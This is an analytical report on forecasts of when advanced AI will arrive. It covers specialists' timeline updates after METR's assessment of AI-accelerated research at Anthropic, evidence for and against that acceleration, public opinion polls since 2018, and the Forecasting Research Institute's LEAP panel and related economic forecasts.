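Most of the change in April 2026 came from the time horizon. METR's revised set of tasks had shown a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The group gave some weight to rapidly growing sales of coding agents, and a little to AI company researchers who kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did.

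The ranges around the August medians were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo largely agreed on how soon it could arrive, but he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, about 40 years before Lifland's equivalent date.

### What changed in November 2026

Less than three months later the group published another update, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR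 was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was therefore 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. The speedup put reality five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

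| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research work Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
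| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The methods in the table give fairly similar results, but they all rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in that evidence would affect them together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain mistakes. They also could not determine why their previous model had assigned such a low probability to what METR found.

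Nine days after the update, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' review, forecasters on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, but by the end of 2024 they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2031. That shift predates the evidence from Anthropic, so METR's report cannot be the only reason that specialists expect AGI soon.

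### Why doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up

A doubling of overall progress is compatible with staff reports of working many times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

The first concerns the two sources of progress, more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

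Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula that weights the two equally, so if computing power stays fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to produce two to three times the output.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra roughly estimates that the speed-up needed today is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

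The match is less reassuring than it looks because Cotra's figure depends on the assumed formula, and she says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. Self-reports can also be weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to them.

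### Evidence for and against an acceleration

METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica notes. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier to train AI on than most real work.

The cause is also disputed. After the assessment came out, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI. These models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced them, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the best models across the industry should now be improving about four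 times as fast as the original trend, and they are not. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models, which would be enough to produce such a doubling.

METR agrees that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and its claim about AI assistance is about the acceleration that continues today. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that claim, along with most of the other evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the most important step in the argument. Before the assessment, Todd looked at public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

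More evidence came in late November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

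This supports short timelines in one important respect, because it shows a sharp acceleration at a second company, on a measure that does not depend on the later stage of training where reasoning models made their gains. But it does not show that AI caused the acceleration. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has similarly described the model released around the time the acceleration began. If gw is right, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly.

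Broader measures of ability also show no matching break. METR suggested a possible reason in a research note of December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, so improvements in pretraining may not show up directly in test scores. Anthropic has also published its loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development.

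Even if AI is speeding up research, it may not be able to come up with good research ideas. AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to supply the ideas too. In a typical run of the AI Futures Project's full model, AI matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is one reason for the early date of February 2027. If AI's taste is still below that level, the date should be later.

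### Company researchers and academics

AI researchers disagree about how close AI is to doing their work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found them through papers, workshops and personal recommendations, and 157 of the 182 people it invited did not take part. The number who held each view is therefore weak evidence of what researchers in general think, and the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

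Most participants expected AI to get better at coding, then take over parts of research, and eventually run whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, and 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how hard it would be to get AI to run whole projects. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to have more trouble with having the ideas. One doctoral student pointed out that even human experts can't reliably recognise an important idea in advance.

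Participants traced the difference partly to experience. A former company researcher recalled hearing many arguments that progress would stop, then seeing them proved wrong. Managers at the companies encourage staff to discuss self-improving AI, while a university researcher who raises the subject risks looking like a crank to colleagues who remember decades of broken promises about AI. The gap in experience may grow, since half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to reserve AI that can do research for internal use, which would leave outsiders knowing even less about the systems that matter most to these forecasts.

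But the companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Some participants said that "deep believers" leave academia to join them. If so, part of the difference existed before anyone saw an unreleased model. The company researchers' views are also not fully independent of the specialists' forecasting models. One researcher planned on METR's time horizon doubling every four months and thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away, which would be spring 2027, counting from the date of the interviews. When such a researcher and the AI Futures Project both give early dates, they may be relying on the same METR data.

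### Do company leaders gain from short timelines?

Sceptical participants argued that AI companies have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do because they depend on investors. A company that says it will automate most office work within five years can justify a higher valuation than one that promises a useful writing assistant, and it may find it easier to hire. A forecaster who calls a date "possible" or says "as early as" a certain year also loses little if nothing happens by then.

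Company leaders can reply that they also warn about the technology they sell. In September 2026, some of them called for the industry to slow down, which they would have little reason to do if they were exaggerating their forecasts to attract investors. According to Cotra, Anthropic also wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress because of AI. Misleading investors in such a filing can bring lawsuits, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. Neither reply is decisive, because a warning that a product may become dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and companies list many risks in these filings that never come about.

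A better reply is that people with less to gain have reached similar dates. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI and wants companies to pause or slow down. In 2025 it moved its dates back because progress was slower than it had expected. A group that only wanted attention would have been less likely to do that. It has also found that company researchers predict early automation in private as well as in public.

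Financial interest therefore can't explain most of the specialists' movement towards earlier dates, though it remains a good reason to discount chief executives' public statements. The companies' influence over the evidence is harder to correct for. The November forecasts rest mainly on data from Anthropic, which decided how much of those data the public could see. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help competitors, which is plausible, but they also prevent critics from checking METR's reasoning.

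## Polls of the general public since 2018

Most of the specialists who expect AI to overtake people within a few years reached that view recently. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Americans with no special knowledge of AI were already giving dates in the 2020s, while published researchers put a similar milestone in the 2060s. In later polls, the public's median answer has ranged from "in two years" to "never". Much of that spread seems to come from how pollsters ask the question and count the answers.

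### An even chance by 2026

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* defines the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median person. The definition excludes tasks such as jury service, as the researchers' survey did.

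| Chance that it exists by | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Median, computing or engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 30–70% | 50% |
| 2038 | 70% | 50–88% | 70% |
| 2068 | 88% | 70–97% | 73% |

Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers using the method Grace's team had used for researchers. The resulting average probability of human-level AI reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

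The 195 respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates, mostly because they gave a 27% chance that the machines would take more than 50 years, compared with 12% for the whole sample. Their estimates for the next decade were nearly the same as everyone else's, so a technical education does little to explain why researchers' dates were so much later.

Asking the public for probabilities rather than years probably didn't make its dates earlier, since researchers asked for probabilities in 2023 gave later dates than those asked for years. But people who have no idea may answer "50%" to mean "who knows?", which looks like a short timeline when the question is about the next ten years. The median answer of 54% is close enough to 50% to make this a real concern.

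The public poll also used a looser definition than the researchers' survey. The Centre for the Governance of AI doubts that this explains the gap, partly because 35 years seemed too large a difference to come from wording. That argument looks weaker now that researchers have given dates 69 years apart for two nearly identical milestones.

Its other argument relies on a pilot from July 2017, in which Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave similar forecasts under another definition. Their median probabilities were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. The Centre describes the definition as the researchers' own, but it quotes wording about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being". That is at least as loose as the main survey's definition, so the pilot does not show what the public would forecast for machines that outperform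 every worker.

### Experts and newspaper readers

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, asked 849 people, both experts and non-experts, when computers would be able to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. Müller and Bostrom had used the same threshold. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives the median answers.

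| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |

The median non-expert was 90% sure that human-level AI would arrive by 2060, while the median AI expert thought the chance was about 50%. Question wording can't explain any of this gap, because all three groups answered the same question.

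 Wording can't account for any of that gap, because all three groups answered the same question.

The choice of respondents might explain the difference. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, and people who answer a survey after reading such an article are not a cross-section of the public. Walsh kept the wording the same but not the kind of sample, while Zhang and Dafoe had a broader sample but changed the wording. Counting from the date of each survey, Zhang and Dafoe's public gave the shortest timeline, followed by Walsh's readers (22 years) and his experts (44 years).

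### From two years to never

The earliest arrival dates predicted by the public come from the Sentience Institute's 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) report questioning 1,099 US adults between May and July. Each question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now", and respondents typed a number. The median answers were two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*.

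The institute deliberately left "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" undefined to learn what people already took them to mean. Respondents evidently understood the terms differently from specialists. They expected AGI three years before human-level AI, though specialists often use the two terms for much the same thing, and they expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. In December 2023, forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in 2032 and a weaker version of it in 2026. A respondent who took "general" to describe a chatbot that can discuss anything may have had something like the weaker version in mind.

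The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents answered questions about human extinction and about banning AI smarter than people before they gave dates, which could have made such AI seem close. The medians also leave out everyone who thought the milestone would never happen.

A Swedish poll shows how much that last choice can matter. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. They first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only people who said yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

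| Expected arrival | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligent machines beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

The median Swede's answer about jobs was therefore "never", while about 13% expected AI to match people within ten years. If one drops the "never" answers, as in the AIMS supplement, the median moves to between 11 and 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. (The paper's summary says that Swedes projected AGI beyond 20 years, but only 5.4% chose that answer.)

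Even that recalculated date is much later than the Americans' estimate of five years for human-level AI. The two polls differ in country, year and wording, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the gap. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more sceptical, because their question resembles the one about full automation, for which researchers gave late dates. Americans may also be more likely to believe that advanced AI will come at all. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), a majority of US adults thought that developers would eventually build superhuman AI.

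### One question on which the groups agree

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put identically worded questions to better samples of researchers and the public. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative group of 825 US adults. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. As in Grace's surveys, some respondents gave probabilities and others named years.

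| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI already exists | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never exists | 10% | 25% |

The public and researchers both gave this kind of AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and a test on the combined forecasts found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.38). So whether the public gives earlier dates than researchers depends on the kind of advanced AI.

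Identical wording would not necessarily close the gap on human-level AI as well, since Walsh used it and still found a gap of 22 years. AI researchers know more than most people about what AI can do, but that gives them little advantage in judging when it will feel anything. Both groups may have been guessing when they answered 2050, which is an obvious year to guess. The survey also took place after ChatGPT's release, when researchers had already moved their dates for HLMI much earlier.

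The public's estimate of 2050 for subjective experience in the 2024 study is harder to reconcile with the AIMS results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that Americans expect sentient AI, like the other milestones in the AIMS surveys, within two to five years. Sentience and subjective experience are similar enough that the two-decade gap between these national samples needs explaining. People asked for a single guess may name a year that seems possible, while people asked for dates at three levels of confidence can distinguish what is possible from what is likely. In the 2024 study, the public gave 2030 as the year for a 10% chance, close to the AIMS guesses. Pollsters could test this explanation by giving each question format to a random half of one sample.

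The 2024 study also offers some evidence on how the missing "never" option affects forecasts. Members of the public who named years couldn't answer "never", and their median year for a 90% chance was 2075. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that something will never happen can't consistently name a year by which it is 90% likely. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the restriction may have made the dates too early, although they found no significant difference between the formats in the year for an even chance. This suggests that the lack of a "never" option distorts the year people give for a 90% chance more than the year they give for an even chance.

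### Other explanations for the early dates

Many respondents had probably never thought about a date before a pollster asked for one. The odd ordering of the AIMS milestones suggests this, as does the Swedish poll, where more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to match humans at every job. Those answers are compatible, since a superintelligence might lack the robots for manual jobs such as bricklaying, but few people are likely to have reasoned that way. The public's stated confidence doesn't help distinguish considered forecasts from improvised ones, because it was close to the researchers' in the study of subjective experience, with medians of 52% for the public and 51% for the researchers.

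A direct test would be to ask the same people again some weeks later and see whether their dates change. Pauketat and colleagues checked for careless or boastful answers by asking whether respondents had heard of three invented names, including a company called Talos Systems. That measures a related problem, whether people claim knowledge they lack, but doesn't show where their dates come from.

There is little evidence for the popular explanation that news and films lead the public to expect human-level AI sooner. The AIMS supplement asked people whether they were science-fiction fans and whether reality matches science fiction. Those who agreed more strongly that it does also trusted AI more and saw slightly more risk in it. These correlations concern trust and risk, so they don't show whether films make people's predicted dates earlier. The people who gave early dates in Walsh's survey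 were reading the news, but he had no comparable group of non-readers.

Daily use of chatbots can't explain the results of the 2017 and 2018 surveys, which came years before ChatGPT. It might have made people in later surveys expect advanced AI sooner, but the little evidence available points the other way. In late 2024 the AIMS team surveyed 1,099 adults from its usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a recruitment website popular with academics. On Prolific, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the usual sample, but only 11% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 17%. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for it (a correlation of 0.14). Neither comparison isolates the effect of using a chatbot, and the two American groups differed in many other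 ways.

Loose definitions are still the most plausible explanation for the earliest dates, but these polls test that explanation only indirectly. A poll could settle the question by giving half of a public sample a loose definition and the other half the researchers' strict one.

### Too fast is not a date

American polls in 2026 have given much clearer results about the pace of AI, which most respondents consider too fast. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. An AP-NORC poll published in October found 64%, 27% and 8% for the same three answers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". In early summer,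 YouGov (2026) found that majorities of both parties said so. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

None of these figures is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. A person can think that AI is moving too fast while expecting human-level AI in 2028, in 2080 or never. One AP-NORC respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, which would not require human-level AI. Among the Swedish respondents, about 41% expected AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment, but only 28% expected it to be able to do every job, so at least one in eight expected the rise in unemployment without human-level AI.

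People can also expect advanced AI soon without being alarmed. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, where the median respondent thought high-level machine intelligence more likely than not within ten years, 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it and most of the rest were neutral. The share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast was 49% in the 2023 AIMS supplement and above 60% in the 2026 polls. The questions differed, and even a real increase could reflect lost jobs, new data centres or distrust of AI companies rather than a change in when people expect advanced AI.

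According to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is...*, 51% of Americans in a 2026 YouGov poll said that AI was evolving faster than they had expected. Few people should have said this if the public of 2018 had firmly expected machines to outdo the median person at almost every task by about 2026. The early dates given in 2018 therefore look more like answers to an unfamiliar question than expectations people held. This would also fit the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's finding that the public expects slower progress than experts do.

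## One panel that asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions

Most comparisons between the groups rely on separate surveys, so differences in wording, year and sample may account for much of the gap between their forecasts. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public every month, asking all three groups the same questions. It calls the project the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and plans to run it for three years. On most questions the public expects slower progress than the experts do, the reverse of what pollsters found in 2017 and 2018.

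### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers as its experts. Over half of the computer scientists were professors, most of them at top-20 institutions, and 20 of the people from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy researchers came from organisations such as Brookings, RAND and AI Now, and made up more than a third of the experts.

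In the first three waves, experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question about the speed of AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are more sceptical of fast AI progress than industry staff. But comparisons between groups of about 70 people can miss modest differences, and most of the industry members don't work at the companies whose leaders give the earliest dates.

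The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population. This can correct for having too many young people or graduates, for example, but it can't correct for differences between how keen survey-takers answer and how people who ignore surveys would.

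In the first three waves, panellists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presents the panel as a way to learn both what the groups believe and why. Sarma and colleagues suggest that asking the same people repeatedly may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise, and to identify which experts respond best to new evidence. Grace's team drew a new sample for each wave, so it had to check whether the dates had changed because different people answered.

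### The experts' date for AGI

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute used its strict definition, under which a commercial system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed excellent lawyers, accountants and programmers but not excellent interpreters would not qualify. But the definition excludes physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people. In a footnote to its summary, the institute instead describes the milestone as a commercial system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

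Panellists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public and does not break the experts' dates down by profession.

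The experts' dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gives a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances, so a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 becomes 40%.

| By the year | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. If it rises steadily, it reaches 50% halfway between those years, in 2057. That is 31 years after the survey, so the experts' timeline barely counts as long. Mistaking 2050 for the median would make it medium. The superforecasters' overall chance is about 40% by 2047, so their true median is also later than the published year.

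This calculation is approximate because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. Suppose that three panellists answer 95% and 2050, 80% and 2040, and 60% and 2070. The medians, 80% and 2050, imply a 40% chance by 2050. But the panellists' individual answers imply chances by 2050 of 47.5%, above 40% and below 30% respectively, so the true median is above 40%. To get the exact figure, the institute would have to combine each person's two answers before taking the median.

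The question is also only indirectly about AI, because panellists are predicting a vote. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 might answer 2050 if they think most colleagues will take another five years to accept that it has arrived. The institute plans to run the panel for only three years, so any vote in 2050 is probably hypothetical.

Even without the correction, the experts' date is later than 2047, the year that published researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. This is surprising, because HLMI also includes physical work. Some of the difference may come from requiring AI to beat very good professionals in every office job, and from waiting for a commercial product and for most of the panel to agree. The panel also includes many people who are not AI researchers. The panel answered before METR's October assessment of Anthropic, after which the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier,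 so the experts may have changed their forecasts since.

### Shorter forecasts and changes of mind

In the eighth wave, the institute also asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success on METR's time-horizon measure. It repeated a question from the first wave, in mid-2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 one of the century (electricity), level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture) and level 10 one of the epoch (the rise of humans).

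| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change in nine months | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

The groups nearly agree about 2026 but disagree by up to nine years about the eight-hour task. When the survey opened, AI could do tasks of 1.5 hours at this success rate, and all three groups expected that length to at least double by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new model reached just over three hours. Going from the lengths they forecast to eight hours takes between one and one and a half more doublings. The superforecasters' dates leave one to two years for this, the experts' at least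 three years and the public's at least ten. If the task length doubled every four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that April, going from 3.4 to eight hours would take about five months.

The experts' two answers therefore imply a sharp slowdown, from one doubling in about seven months to little more than one doubling in at least three years. Some panellists may have had reasons for this, such as believing that long tasks are disproportionately hard. But many probably answered the two questions separately, without working out how fast AI would have to improve between the two dates.

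On the impact scale, about three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. But the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but by spring 2026 they most often chose "century".

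In the first three waves, the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts, predicting less progress on 26% of forecasts and more on only 4%. By the eighth wave they had halved the gap in expected impact, and they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour task. Most have no career in AI to protect, so their shift is better evidence than the same shift among company staff would be. The public's views hardly changed, and their distance from the experts' grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

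### A question about other people's answers

The panel's most widely quoted early result came from a badly reported question. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between them. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

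In fact, the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not the chance that the scenario would happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, shows how much the two numbers can differ.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. On average, the share choosing "rapid" will be

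0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is her best answer because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. A reader wants to know the 23%, which differs from both answers.

Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. As titotal points out, the institute's own team also confused the different versions. The published 23% probably combines answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

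The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the forecasts can be scored. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and then adding a question that can be scored. This seems better, since the institute could report the first answer and use the second to test accuracy.

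A commenter on the post also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. A panellist who expects less progress can only choose "slow", so the three options may make substantial progress look like the minimum.

These criticisms concern one of the 18 questions and don't undermine forecasts of measurable things such as electricity use. The AGI question has a milder version of the same fault because it depends on the panel's future opinion, but it does ask for a probability. Good Judgment later made another complaint about how the institute reports its results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the blog post on the fifth wave left out nuance about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting.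 Good Judgment maintains the pool of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.

### Fast AI and ordinary growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper on how AI will affect the American economy, uses similar scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts finished it.

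The economists expected a good deal of progress in AI but little change in economic growth. On average they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, including 14% for rapid. Their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with a recent average of 2.4%. If progress were rapid, they expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the AI professionals expected 5.3%. Many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

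Forecasts like these could differ because people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy. Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI progress would bring 8% growth and slower progress 2%. If one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, their average forecasts are 4.4% and 2.6%, and they disagree only about speed. Their forecasts would also differ if both gave rapid progress a 10% chance but one expected it to bring 8% growth and the other 3%, in which case they would disagree only about its economic effects.

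Karger and colleagues used this distinction to divide up the total spread (the variance) in the economists' forecasts of growth by 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
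| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where they disagree with each other, their differing views of AI's effects account for about 50 times as much of the spread as their differing views of how fast AI will improve. The same pattern holds for employment and inequality. Karger and colleagues contrast this with Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the economics of AI mainly because they disagree about how fast it will improve.

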